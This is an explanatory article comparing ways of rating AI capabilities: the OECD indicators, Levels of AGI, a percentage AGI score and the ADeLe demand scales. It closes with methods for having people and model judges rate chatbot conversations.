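| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero, a program that plays board games | 2 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Language models | 2 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Language models | 3 |
| Vision | 3 | Vision systems | – |
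| Manipulation | 2 | Factory robot arms | – |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery and industrial robots | – |

No single machine had this whole profile, so a reader who took the third column as a description of "AI" would imagine a chatbot as inventive as AlphaZero and as reliable as a planner.

In its problem-solving rating, the OECD considered that language models could take on problems described in everyday words, a level 3 ability, but could reliably solve only the kinds of problem found at level 1. Its experts evidently did not find the levels to be cumulative for these systems.

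### Why everything landed at 2 or 3

All nine ratings fell in the lower middle of the OECD's five-level scales, which the OECD acknowledges is an indirect result of how it built them. The experts listed the main steps in each field, from the past to full human equivalence, and put what AI had already achieved at the lower levels and what remained at levels 4 and 5.

This method will usually place the state of the art near the middle of the scale, whatever its quality. A group that had built such scales in 2015 would probably also have rated that year's best systems at 2 or 3. So the ratings are not evidence that AI in 2024 was halfway to human ability. The project team's conclusion that AI was still well behind people on every scale may well have been right at the time, but the scales could hardly have produced any other result. A later rating on unchanged scales would be more informative,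 because a move from 3 to 4 would mean that AI could now do something it recently could not.

The scales also place some of the same difficulties at different levels. Hallucination, the tendency of language models to state false information fluently, should disappear at level 5 on the knowledge scale. The critical thinking that would prevent it appears at level 5 on the language scale, but critical evaluation of knowledge appears at level 3 on the metacognition scale. The OECD attributes this to different views of how hard the problem is and suggests harmonising the scales later. The Swiss scale was more consistent in this respect, since its descriptors with similar content tended to be placed close together.

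### What has happened since 2024

The experts rated systems such as GPT-4o and an early preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. The team left two stronger reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek's R1, to the next edition, along with the agents companies released in 2025. The ratings therefore describe systems as of late 2024 and are unsuitable for judging what a chatbot can do now.

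The OECD planned a first update for the beginning of 2026. It also planned to launch an expert panel, modelled on a University of Chicago panel of economists, that would answer monthly questions about AI's abilities. It planned a separate study to identify likely breakthroughs and a workshop to discuss which levels lack good tests, with work on new tests to begin in 2027.

Most of this seems to be running late. The OECD's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities*, which had comments from readers by February 2026, still described the indicators as a "beta version" and listed keeping them up to date as a priority for the year. In June the project's page, the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, featured a new measure of how far AI might affect occupations but announced no revised ratings and no panel. The OECD may have done more than it has announced.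 It has at least opened a repository where researchers can submit tests for particular abilities and levels, and it hopes to build this into a comprehensive collection.

### Rating capabilities instead of tasks

Economists who study automation usually divide jobs into tasks and ask which ones a machine could do. The OECD considers this a major advance on treating each occupation as a unit, but a poor way to describe AI. Work involves thousands or tens of thousands of tasks but only a small number of basic capabilities. Most tasks also draw on several capabilities at once, and a new technique may improve one of them without improving the others.

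Handling a billing dispute, for instance, involves reading an invoice, following the customer's story, working out who is right and keeping them calm. If a new model reasons better but is no better with angry people, an analyst who rates each task separately has to reconsider this task and thousands of others, while one who uses capability levels can change one number and recalculate. This is an advantage when models change every few months.

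Policy makers mostly want to know about jobs, so the ability levels have to be linked to the tasks people do at work. The OECD's *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators* describes a plan for doing this. Job experts judge what level of each ability an occupation or task requires, and the OECD uses statistics and AI to extend their judgements to O*NET, a US database of about 900 occupations. It then subtracts AI's level from the required level.

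The OECD works through the example of a teacher who adapts lessons to pupils' varying needs. It tentatively puts this task at level 5 for both language and social interaction, and at level 4 for problem solving. AI's 2024 ratings were two levels lower for language and problem solving, and three levels lower for social interaction.

The result of this plan is the AI Exposure Measure, which the OECD (2026) published with a Capability Gap index across the nine abilities. A low gap means that AI is close to what an occupation requires. Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* reports these values for groups of occupations:

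| Occupations | Gap index |
|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 0.8 |
| Production | 2.0 |
| Food preparation and serving | 2.5 |
| Sales | 2.6 |
| Legal | 5.8 |
| Educational instruction | 5.8 |
| Community and social service | 6.4 |

Billing clerks and data entry keyers are at or near zero. If AI's cognitive abilities rose by one level, high exposure would spread to computing, business and finance, and parts of management and the life sciences. The magazine presents the clerical results as an immediate risk of displacement, a stronger claim than the OECD makes. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* explains that the index measures potential exposure and does not predict automation or job losses, which also depend on costs, regulation and what people choose to adopt.

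The order of the occupations is plausible, but the numbers are less reliable. A value such as 0.8 comes from arithmetic on levels, and nobody has shown that the step from 2 to 3 in language is as large as the same step in manipulation, or even as the step from 3 to 4 in language. If the index uses the best-of-field ratings, it may also credit AI with a combination of abilities that no single system has, which would make some gaps look too small. Unless the OECD re-rated AI for the index, the starting levels date from 2024, which would make other gaps look too large.

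The 2025 plan treats an occupation as open to full automation once AI has all the capabilities the occupation requires, but a system with each of those capabilities may be unable to use them together. Even if a billing clerk's work met that test, a company would still have to try a system on its own invoices. The OECD considers its own indicators too broad for evaluating specific AI applications.

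### Percentiles of skilled adults

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, defines its levels by how a system's performance ranks against people's. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive abilities. A system is Emerging if it is equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better. It is Competent if it reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, Expert at the 90th, Virtuoso at the 99th, and Superhuman if it outperforms everyone. Skilled adults are those who have the relevant skill, so for these percentiles a system's written English is compared only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English.

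Defining levels by percentiles of human performance makes the scale norm-referenced, while the OECD's descriptors are mostly criterion-referenced. A percentile is easy to understand and makes clear which people the system is compared with, but it doesn't show whether the system can do the job. If most customer-service staff handle billing disputes badly, a chatbot at the 50th percentile handles them badly too.

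The top levels also require many comparisons to establish, and no sample can show that a system outperforms everyone. Suppose a system beats all 100 skilled adults in a random sample. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, this shows only that at most about 3 per cent of such adults would beat it, but Virtuoso allows only 1 per cent. The system would have to beat about 300 in a row to qualify, since 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times is just under 0.05.

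The OECD criticises the Superhuman level as abstract and hard to measure. This criticism is fair, but the OECD's own level 5, which requires unlimited social memory and mastery of any social problem, is at least as hard to test.

In March 2026 Google DeepMind published *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a cognitive framework that puts more weight on a system's profile across different abilities. It divides cognition into ten faculties, including attention, memory, reasoning and social cognition. Evaluators would give the same tasks to the system and to a demographically representative sample of adults, then locate the system within the human results for each faculty. This is closer to how psychologists build tests for people. But comparing systems with adults in general, rather than skilled adults, sets a lower standard for specialised work, because most adults have never done tasks such as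 drafting a contract.

### A percentage of a well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) gives each system a single percentage score. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The score covers ten broad abilities, each worth 10 per cent, taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of human test results. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27 per cent, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57 per cent. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

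Equal weights are simple and transparent, but they are a convention. Nothing in the psychology implies that auditory processing contributes exactly as much to general intelligence as reasoning does.

The schemes differ most when a system's abilities are very uneven. An example would be a chatbot that recalls facts better than any living person, forgets everything a customer tells it once the conversation ends, and matches a well-educated adult in everything else.

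| Scheme | Superhuman recall | No new long-term memory | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Shares a scale with learning and memory | Holds that scale down, probably to level 3 | Nine separate levels |
| *Levels of AGI* | Superhuman as a narrow ability | May not affect the general level | Set by performance on most cognitive tasks |
| DeepMind's 2026 framework | Top of the human range on recall tasks | Bottom of the range on tasks that need it | A profile of ten faculties |
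| *A Definition of AGI* | 10 per cent, with no credit for exceeding people | 0 out of 10 per cent | 90 per cent |

The OECD gives a profile, but here the strength and the weakness fall within the same scale, so a middling level 3 hides both. Under *Levels of AGI*, a Competent general system has to reach the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks, so the label can hide a serious weakness in a few of them. The percentage score always falls because of the missing memory, but never by more than 10 points, even if the gap makes the system useless for its job.

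Hendrycks and colleagues compare a system with an AGI score of 90 per cent but no long-term memory to a person with amnesia, and recommend publishing the ten separate scores alongside the total. For a helpline, the separate scores are more useful than the total, because a chatbot with a high total may still make customers explain their disputes again every day.

How much a profile reveals also depends on how it divides abilities. DeepMind's ten faculties and the ten abilities of Hendrycks and colleagues would probably reveal the missing memory, because both separate it from factual knowledge, or at least test it with separate tasks. Other weaknesses within broad categories such as "reasoning" or "social cognition" could still go unnoticed, and a system can also be uneven within a single level.

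### Expert judgement without a common test

The most serious objection to the OECD's ratings is that experts assigned them without giving the same test to every system or to a comparison group of people. The method chapter gives no figure for how often two experts working separately would choose the same level. Small groups wrote the scales, and experts from the same network assigned the ratings. North's old complaint about language scales applies here, since a committee can agree on a descriptor's level and still be wrong.

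The OECD would prefer formal tests with comparable results for machines and people, but such tests don't yet exist for many abilities, including most of social interaction and creativity. Until they do, it uses the available evidence, including competitions and analyses of single systems, and fills the gaps with judgement, because governments already have to make decisions about schools and jobs. Rating only what researchers can test now would also bias the results towards abilities that are easy to test, which are often the ones AI is good at.

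This is a good reason to use expert judgement, and DeepMind's experience supports it. When DeepMind published its 2026 framework, it opened a public competition for new tests of the five faculties where it saw the largest gaps, including social cognition. The argument is weaker for language, where thousands of tests exist and the uncertain step is deciding which level a test result supports.

The lack of a test also doesn't explain why the judgements were not better controlled. The Swiss team had no common test either, but its linked questionnaires and shared videos let it correct for severe and lenient raters. The OECD could similarly ask a few dozen experts to independently rate the same recorded conversations against the social interaction descriptors. The results would show which descriptors experts understand in the same way, and whether catching a waiter's eye is really harder for machines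 than taking turns at an intersection. The planned monthly panel would be a step in this direction if its members answered separately and the OECD published the spread of their answers.

Until then, the descriptors are more useful than the ratings. They draw attention to abilities that few benchmarks test, such as knowing when to interrupt, and a developer can test one of these abilities without agreeing that it belongs at level 4. Where tests exist, researchers can avoid much of the guesswork by calculating levels from the results, as they do with the ADeLe scales, which rate how much of each ability a task demands.

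## Levels computed from the demands of tasks

A benchmark score can justify a capability level only if someone has judged how hard the benchmark's questions are. The OECD's experts judged the difficulty of whole benchmarks, whereas Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, judged each question. They rated 16,108 questions by how much of each of 18 abilities they require, gave them to 15 language models, and calculated each model's level on an ability from the level of demand at which it began to fail more often than it succeeded. They call the set of rated questions ADeLe, short for Annotated-Demand-Levels.

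With this method, raters judge whether a question demands a 3 for reasoning, rather than whether a model deserves one. Unlike models, questions stay the same from one year to the next. *Nature* published the work in 2026, with a long supplement in which Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues tried other raters and other ways of predicting success.

### The 18 demands

The team adapted ADeLe's general abilities from an earlier taxonomy that draws on human psychology, research on animals, and AI. In that taxonomy, a task either needed an ability or didn't, whereas ADeLe's rubrics grade how much of the ability a task needs, from 0 to 5+.

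| Group | Demands |
|---|---|
| General abilities | Attention and scanning; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; learning and abstraction; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; knowing what one knows and doesn't know; mind modelling and social cognition; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial and physical reasoning |
| Knowledge | Applied sciences; formal sciences; natural sciences; social sciences and humanities; everyday knowledge |
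| Other sources of difficulty | Atypicality; volume |

The last group covers features that can make a question hard but have little to do with ability. Atypicality is how unlikely the question, or one like it, is to have appeared on the internet or in textbooks. A model may answer a very typical question from memory. Volume depends on how long a competent person would need to answer. Ten simple additions that all have to be right are harder than one, although the arithmetic is no more advanced.

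A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the chance that a random guess is wrong, so it is 75 per cent for a multiple-choice question with four options. It describes the question's format, and models have no level on it.

### Mind modelling, level by level

Each rubric describes the ability and then six levels, with three example tasks for each. The levels are 0 (no demand), 1 (very low), 2 (low), 3 (intermediate), 4 (high) and 5+ (very high). Zhou and colleagues wanted a 3 on one scale to be comparable with a 3 on another, so they adopted a rule of thumb based on how many people could answer correctly. A question's level is the lowest number *l* for which at least 95 per cent of samples of 10^*l* people include someone who gets it right. The preprint says the highest, but the lowest must be intended, because larger samples always meet the condition too.

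The rule implies a range of success rates for each level. The table lists these ranges alongside the stages of schooling the team had in mind for the knowledge scales.

| Level | Sample size | People who would answer correctly | Knowledge scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 95 per cent or more | No knowledge needed |
| 1 | 10 | 26 to 95 per cent | Elementary school |
| 2 | 100 | 3 to 26 per cent | Middle school |
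| 3 | 1,000 | 0.3 to 3 per cent | High school |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.03 to 0.3 per cent | Undergraduate |
| 5+ | 100,000 or more | Under 0.03 per cent | Graduate |

The scale most relevant to conversation is mind modelling and social cognition. It covers working out what other people believe, want, intend and feel, and how these might combine to determine what they do next. A question at level 0 needs none of this. For example, a logic puzzle that starts from "all A are B" and "some B are C" and asks how A relates to E is at level 0 on this scale, but may be at level 4 for logical reasoning.

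Levels 1 to 3 cover very low to intermediate demands. For level 4, Zhou and colleagues suggest the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists use with young children. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. Predicting where Sally will look for the marble requires keeping track of her belief, which is no longer true.

Both the human raters and GPT-4o assigned level 5 to an item about a celebrity who is the subject of gossip. If she says nothing, the public will believe the rumours, and if she denies them, they will spread faster. Answering the item requires considering how an audience will interpret both her silence and her denial.

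The order of these examples is sensible, but they don't fit the rule. Most children pass the Sally-Anne test by about the age of five, whereas under the rule at most 3 people in 1,000 can answer a level 4 question. It's also hard to believe that fewer than 3 people in 10,000 could answer a question about the celebrity's dilemma. The levels on this scale seem to reflect how elaborate the social reasoning is, not how rare it is. A model that scores 4 for both mind modelling and physics has not shown equally unusual ability in both.

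### Choosing and rating the questions

The team collected its questions mainly from benchmarks in the 2024 proceedings of six AI conferences. The final set covers 63 tasks from 20 benchmarks, including law school entrance exams, medical calculations, chemistry, and puzzles about who is telling the truth. The team used a benchmark only if models as good as GPT-4 got less than 75 per cent of it right. It also left out tasks that call for long answers or have several valid ones, because automatic graders can't mark them reliably.

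OpenAI's GPT-4o then rated each question on 18 rubrics, producing 289,944 ratings. Each prompt contained one question, one rubric and an instruction to reason step by step before giving a whole number from 0 to 5.

The team also used GPT-4o to clean the set, removing about 16 per cent of the original 21,996 questions because it judged that the stored answer was surely wrong or that the question was surely subjective or ambiguous. A researcher who checked 50 of the questions with supposedly wrong answers agreed with GPT-4o on 32 per cent, disagreed on 6 per cent and was uncertain about the rest. Later the team dropped a further 12 per cent or so because GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet disagreed about whether GPT-4o had answered them correctly. Such filtering is reasonable for a test of knowledge, but it removes ambiguous questions, and chatbots often have to work out what real customers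 mean by ambiguous messages.

### How well the raters agreed

Five of the paper's co-authors rated a sample of 900 questions, 50 for each rubric. Three of the five rated each question independently. They then met to discuss any question on which their ratings differed by two levels or more, and settled smaller differences by majority vote.

Before the meeting, their agreement averaged 0.83 on an index called r_WG, where 1 means identical ratings and 0 means that the ratings vary as much as random ones would. Agreement was lowest for knowledge of the social sciences, at 0.70, and was 0.77 for mind modelling. GPT-4o's agreement with the final human ratings was 0.86, both on average and for mind modelling. In one passage, the preprint calls this average a Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly two raters order things. Its detailed methods section and the *Nature* supplement both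 treat the figure as r_WG, which is almost certainly right.

The difference matters because r_WG is easy to overestimate. It compares the variance of the ratings with the variance of random ones, which is 35/12, or about 2.92, on a six-point scale. If two raters always differ by exactly one level, the variance of each pair of ratings is 0.5, and

r_WG = 1 − 0.5 / 2.92 = 0.83

An average of 0.86 is therefore compatible with frequent disagreements of one level, which by the rule of thumb above is roughly a tenfold difference in how many people can answer the question. Over thousands of questions, random errors of this size largely cancel out when an analyst estimates a model's ability. They matter much more when someone wants to know whether a single task is safe to give to the model.

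Agreement among co-authors is also a fairly easy test, since people who have spent months with a set of rubrics share an understanding of them that outsiders lack. Even so, some of the five co-authors could not explain their own ratings afterwards, possibly because they were tired. The choice of model, however, made little difference. Zhou and colleagues repeated the ratings with DeepSeek-V3 and a much smaller Llama model, whose agreement with the human consensus was 0.83 and 0.74 respectively.

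### From answers to an ability

Once the questions have their ratings, calculating a model's ability takes four steps:

1. Give the model all the questions and mark each answer right or wrong.
2. For each level of one demand, such as knowledge of the natural sciences, keep only the questions on which no other demand has a higher level.
3. Work out the share of right answers at each level.
4. Fit a falling S-shaped curve to these shares and find the level at which the model has a 50 per cent chance of success.

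The second step removes misleading failures. If a question about a drug dose is at level 2 for arithmetic and level 5 for medical knowledge, a model that gets it wrong probably lacked the medical knowledge, so the question shouldn't count against its arithmetic. According to the preprint, a question still counts towards an ability if another demand is equally high. *ADeLe v1.0*, the project's web page at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, describes a stricter version in which every other demand must be lower. With ties included, a question at level 3 for both arithmetic and logic counts towards both curves, so a weakness in logic can still lower the estimate for arithmetic.

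The curve in the fourth step has the form

P = 1 / (1 + e^(s(d − a)))

P is the probability of success, d is the demand level, a is the model's ability and s is the steepness of the curve. This is the Rasch model with an adjustable slope, except that raters supply the difficulties in advance.

For Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model from Meta, about 3,785 questions remained for knowledge of the natural sciences. The model got 62 per cent of them right, and its estimated ability was 4.3. Unlike the percentage, this estimate is meant not to depend on the mix of easy and hard questions. Zhou and colleagues point out that repeating each of the 699 questions at level 5 five hundred times would lower the model's score to below 40 per cent. But the share of right answers at level 5 would stay the same, and so would the curve and the ability.

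A model with an ability of 4.3 will fail a good many questions at level 4 and some at level 3. As North and Jones said of language tests, a 50 per cent chance is a low standard. The owner of a helpline may want nine disputes in ten to end well. If s is 1, a success rate of 90 per cent requires a demand about 2.2 levels below the ability, so this model would reach that rate only up to about level 2.1. The steepness is therefore as important to a buyer as the ability, but the profiles give only the ability.

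### What the curve assumes

To make sure that every fitted curve falls as the level rises, the team added an imaginary data point at level 20 with a success rate of zero and gave it half of the total weight. A model would plausibly fail at level 20, but because the curve falls whatever the data, it can't show whether a model fails at level 2 and succeeds at level 4. Reeder's old experiment with translation systems found that kind of reversal, and checking for it here requires the raw success rates at each level.

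The extra point also affects the results of the strongest models. OpenAI's o1 still answered many level 5 questions correctly, so on some scales its ability, the 50 per cent point, is extrapolated to a level above 5, where there are no questions.

The team measures ability as the area under the curve from level 0 upwards, which is ln(1 + e^(sa)) / s, rather than as the 50 per cent point, a. For a strong model the two are nearly the same. If s is 1 and a is 4.3, the area is 4.31. But with the same s, a very weak model whose 50 per cent point is at 0 gets an ability of 0.69. Using the area means that no ability can be negative, but it slightly overstates the ability of the weakest models.

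Zhou and colleagues also claim that ratios on their scales are meaningful, so that a question at level 6 makes twice the demand of one at level 3. Their explanation is that doubling the level halves the log-odds of success, but this is not generally true of their own curve. With s at 1, a model of ability 6 has log-odds of 4 at level 2 and 2 at level 4, which is half. For a model of ability 5, the log-odds fall from 3 to 1 between the same levels. It is safer to treat the levels as ordered steps of uncertain size, as with the CEFR and the OECD scales.

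### Comparing a profile with a task

Models and questions each have a profile, made up of 18 ability levels for a model and 18 demand levels for a question. Comparing the two profiles gives a prediction of whether the model will answer correctly and a reason for that prediction. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with a system that has only four abilities, at levels (1, 2, 4, 2), and a task with demands of (0, 4, 1, 0).

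| | Ability 1 | Ability 2 | Ability 3 | Ability 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System's level | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Task's demand | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Difference | +1 | −2 | +3 | +2 |
| Chance of success if s is 1 | 73 per cent | 12 per cent | 95 per cent | 88 per cent |

The levels predict that the system will fail the task, because its second ability is two levels too low. If that ability were mind modelling, better arithmetic wouldn't help. A developer would have to improve the system's grasp of what people think, or give it tasks that require less mind modelling.

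The prediction of failure assumes that one missing ability is enough to sink a task. In the supplement, Zhou and colleagues also tried a formula that turns all the differences into one probability by averaging, and it doesn't make that assumption. For the example, the geometric mean of the four chances is

(0.73 × 0.12 × 0.95 × 0.88)^(1/4) ≈ 0.52

so the system should succeed about half the time. The ordinary average gives 67 per cent. The more abilities there are, the less a single gap counts. If a model had two levels to spare on 17 demands and fell two levels short on the eighteenth, the geometric mean would be 79 per cent. (These sums leave out the formula's extra term for guessing.)

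The averaging formula still ranked questions fairly well by how likely a model was to get them right, but its probabilities were less accurate. With the geometric mean, they were off by about 21 percentage points on average. Whether abilities can make up for one another probably depends on the task. A chatbot with excellent general knowledge may guess what a customer who makes a vague request wants, but that knowledge won't help it settle a dispute if it has misunderstood who is accusing whom.

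### Why new models do not move the scale

Item response theory, the family of methods that includes the Rasch model, uses a table of who got which questions right to estimate both the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test takers. A question counts as difficult if most test takers get it wrong. This works well for people, because next year's adults will be much like this year's, but AI models change much faster.

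If an analyst sets the zero of the scale at the average ability of five models, and a year later adds five models that average two logits higher, the zero moves up by one logit. Every old model's score then drops by one logit, although its answers haven't changed. She can correct this with anchor items, as the Swiss team did when it linked its questionnaires, but anchors work only if the questions keep their order of difficulty. If the new models are much better at mathematics and only slightly better at history, a hard algebra question may now be easier than a question about the Hanseatic League, and no single shift of the scale will correct the positions of both.

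A similar problem affects studies that infer the basic abilities of language models from correlations between the models' scores. The supplement mentions two such studies. One found three underlying factors, and the other found only one. Zhou and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the studies used different samples of models, although they were only a few months apart.

In ADeLe, the rubric determines the difficulty of a question, and a model's ability is estimated only from its own answers. Adding new models to the comparison would therefore not change GPT-4o's profile. This is an advantage over leaderboards and item response theory, and it makes the scales suitable for following progress over several years.

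But the scale still depends on other things. The rule of thumb refers to people, so the levels depend on assumptions about what people can do. Someone who rates new questions with a different model, or a later version of GPT-4o, may get slightly different levels. According to the supplement, removing questions on which another demand is higher also makes the results depend on how the demands are correlated in this particular set. For example, if nearly all the questions that demand a lot of mind modelling are also long, a model that handles long questions badly will seem to have poor social understanding.

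The difficulty of the Swiss descriptors came from ratings of real learners, whereas ADeLe's levels are GPT-4o's judgements from reading the tasks. This makes the levels independent of the models under test, but they could be wrong about how difficult tasks are for models.

The team therefore checked whether success falls as each demand rises, using only questions on which no other demand was higher. The correlation was negative for 17 of the 18 demands and reasonably clear (stronger than −0.25) for 14. The four weak cases were spatial reasoning, knowledge of the social sciences, everyday knowledge, and mind modelling. In the supplement, the team attributes these weak results to a shortage of suitable questions, which may well be right. Until someone collects more, there is little evidence that the levels of the mind-modelling scale are in the right order for machines.

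### What the benchmarks turned out to measure

The ratings can also show whether a benchmark measures what its makers claim. Zhou and colleagues checked benchmarks for sensitivity and specificity. A benchmark is sensitive if its questions cover a wide range of levels on the ability it is supposed to measure, and specific if they demand little of any other ability.

Few of the 20 benchmarks had both. A set of civil service exam questions, presented by its makers as a test of logical reasoning, also makes considerable demands on nearly everything else except spatial reasoning and verbal expression, so a model could fail it for lack of vocabulary or knowledge. Three benchmarks of reasoning about time cover such a narrow range of levels that they would hardly distinguish a good model from a very good one. The specialised benchmarks in chemistry and medicine did at least make high demands on the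 relevant knowledge.

Success on these benchmarks also depended heavily on three features that aren't abilities, namely how unusual a question is (atypicality), how long it is (volume) and how hard its answer is to guess (unguessability). The supplement reports that these three alone predicted a model's right and wrong answers with a score of 0.74 on the usual measure, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. All 19 numbers together scored 0.84. A high benchmark score may therefore partly reflect short, familiar, multiple-choice questions rather than reasoning.

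These findings depend on GPT-4o's ratings being right, and a benchmark's range may sometimes look narrow only because the scale is coarse. For example, two questions about dates can both be at level 2 but differ considerably in difficulty. Even so, this check takes little effort and can catch a badly named test before anyone uses it to assign a level.

### How well the levels predict success

A level is useful to a buyer mainly if she can use it to predict how a system will perform on untested tasks. For each of the 15 models, the team trained a small statistical program, called an assessor, to predict from a question's 19 numbers whether the model would answer correctly. They compared it with two alternatives that use the question's text. One averages numerical codes for the words, and the other is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that the team trained for the purpose.

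They tested all three on new questions from familiar tasks, on new tasks, and on new benchmarks. The supplement adds a much simpler method for comparison, in which GPT-4o rates the difficulty of each question from 1 to 5. The table shows how often each method predicts a higher chance of success on a question that the model got right than on one that it got wrong. A result of 0.5 is no better than chance.

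| Test questions | ADeLe's 19 numbers | Word codes | Trained Llama | One difficulty rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New questions, familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

(The supplement's captions for the difficulty ratings appear to swap new tasks and new benchmarks. The last column follows the comparison figures printed in the same captions.)

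On familiar tasks, ADeLe's numbers did no better than the trained Llama, but the assessor using them took about 4 seconds to train, while the Llama model took about 300 hours on a graphics processor. ADeLe did better on new tasks. The word codes became useless on new benchmarks, presumably because the assessor using them had learned which topics a model was good at, and the new topics were different. ADeLe's predictions were also better calibrated. When its assessor gave a 70 per cent chance of success on a new benchmark, the true rate was typically within about 4 points of that, compared with about 12 points for the trained Llama.

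This is good evidence that the demand levels capture something general. The evidence for 18 separate abilities is weaker. On new benchmarks, asking GPT-4o for a single difficulty rating gave 0.70, and rating 18 demands raised this only to 0.75. An assessor that used just six of the 19 numbers reached 0.74. A profile may explain a failure much better than an overall rating does, but most of its 18 levels add little to the prediction.

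The results were also worse for the better models. From familiar tasks to new benchmarks, the figure fell from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o and from 0.85 to 0.71 for o1. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very hard questions. o1 got 84 per cent of the whole set right, which left relatively few failures to show where its limits are, and later models would probably leave even fewer.

### What the profiles showed

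In the profiles of the 15 models, knowledge depended mostly on size, so small models trained on the output of larger ones still scored lower on it. Models that reason at length before answering, such as o1 and the smaller models trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1, were better at logical and quantitative reasoning, as expected. They were also better at identifying relevant information and, more surprisingly, at mind modelling. Even a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters showed the improvement.

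Longer reasoning might help a chatbot answer written questions about beliefs, since many of them are puzzles that require keeping track of who saw what. But only about 300 questions were left for the mind-modelling curves, and Zhou and colleagues advise caution. A model that gets better at such puzzles may still not get better at understanding people, such as noticing that a customer is about to lose patience.

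All 15 models are now old, so their profiles don't show what a current chatbot can do. This is less of a problem for the method than for most benchmarks, because anyone can run a new model on the same questions and place it on the same scales. The shortage of hard questions is a bigger obstacle. Zhou and colleagues propose keeping the present rubrics and adding a second set, from 5 to 10+, for questions that are now at the top. That would keep the old levels valid if raters can tell a 7 from an 8. If the rule of thumb still applied, only a few people in a hundred million could answer a level 8 question, and it isn't clear how any rater, human or machine, could recognize one.

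### Questions are not conversations

ADeLe consists of written questions with one answer each. The model replies once, and nobody interrupts it, misunderstands it or changes the request halfway through. In CEFR terms, ADeLe tests reception, some production and hardly any interaction. An ability of 5 in verbal comprehension is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot can handle a billing dispute, even if every message in the dispute is at level 2.

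The team fixed its 18 scales in advance, so the profile will not show a weakness that none of them covers. No scale directly covers remembering what a user said earlier and replacing it when the user corrects it. The attention and scanning scale comes closest, but finding a telephone number in a long text is easier than knowing which of two numbers still applies. A chatbot that confuses the two could have an excellent profile and still send the engineer's text message to the wrong person. The scales also leave out propensities, meaning what a system tends to do. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, by one of the paper's secondary authors, presents them as a future extension.

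These gaps exist because benchmark makers had produced few good tests of social understanding by 2024, and the team could only rate what existed. The method could also work for conversations. For example, an evaluator could write a rubric for repairing misunderstandings, with level 1 for a partner who asks to hear something again and level 4 for one who hasn't noticed that he has misunderstood. She could then rate a few hundred staged conversations for this demand and calculate a chatbot's ability as before.

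Marking conversations would be much harder because a dispute can end well in several ways, with a refund, an explanation or an apology. ADeLe left out tasks with several valid answers because automatic graders could not mark them reliably. For conversations, the evaluator first has to find raters who can tell a good ending from a bad one.

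## Who rates the conversation: people and model judges

Suppose a company stages 20 billing disputes to test how well its chatbot repairs misunderstandings. In one, the customer gives an invoice number and corrects it two messages later, but the chatbot keeps quoting the old one. Somebody has to assign this transcript a level, and two careful people may choose different ones. A model judge is cheaper but makes many of the same errors.

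### From a transcript to a level

The evaluator first decides how much of the conversation to rate at once. Rating each turn shows where a conversation went wrong, but a reply such as "It's the March one" could be excellent or a blunder, depending on what came before. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) therefore scores each turn based on the whole dialogue up to that point. Isolated sentences give raters even less context, which may be why the annotators in the study by Gendron and colleagues agreed on so few CEFR labels.

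Some descriptors, such as those about which partner does the work, apply only to a whole conversation. Raters also need several conversations with different customers and problems to assign a level, because the chatbot may have done well in one by luck.

The rater then decides whether a conversation contains any evidence of the ability. If the customer never corrects anything, the transcript contains no evidence about repair, and the right entry is "not applicable". In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test of chatbots in mental health conversations with adolescents, clinicians marked whether each criterion applied and, if so, whether the chatbot met it, partly met it or missed it. The model judge also had to cite the messages behind its score. Citations make disagreements easier to settle, because one rater may have overlooked the message where the chatbot quoted the old number.

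Raters usually train on anchors, which are transcripts that illustrate a level of the scale. They rate a few, compare results and clarify the rubric where they interpreted it differently. The *SAFE-Teen* clinicians did this in two rounds, first with 10 conversations and then with 20. This improved the rubric, but several difficulties remained.

Raters should rate one ability at a time, scoring every transcript for repair before starting on courtesy. They should also work independently at first. The *SAFE-Teen* clinicians recorded their own judgements before seeing the automated result, because it might have influenced them.

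When ratings differ, the evaluator can take the majority or the median, or ask the raters to discuss the case, as ADeLe's human raters did when they were two levels apart. Discussion helps raters notice messages they missed, but it can also let the most confident rater decide the result. The evaluator should therefore calculate agreement from the original ratings.

### How raters go wrong

Raters make other errors besides severity. In the halo effect, a rater's general impression influences separate ratings, as when a polite chatbot gets high marks for accuracy. Some raters avoid extremes and choose a middle level when they are unsure. Drift is a change in a rater's standard over time. For example, a mediocre transcript may look good after fifty bad ones. Raters can check for drift by rating a few early transcripts again at the end.

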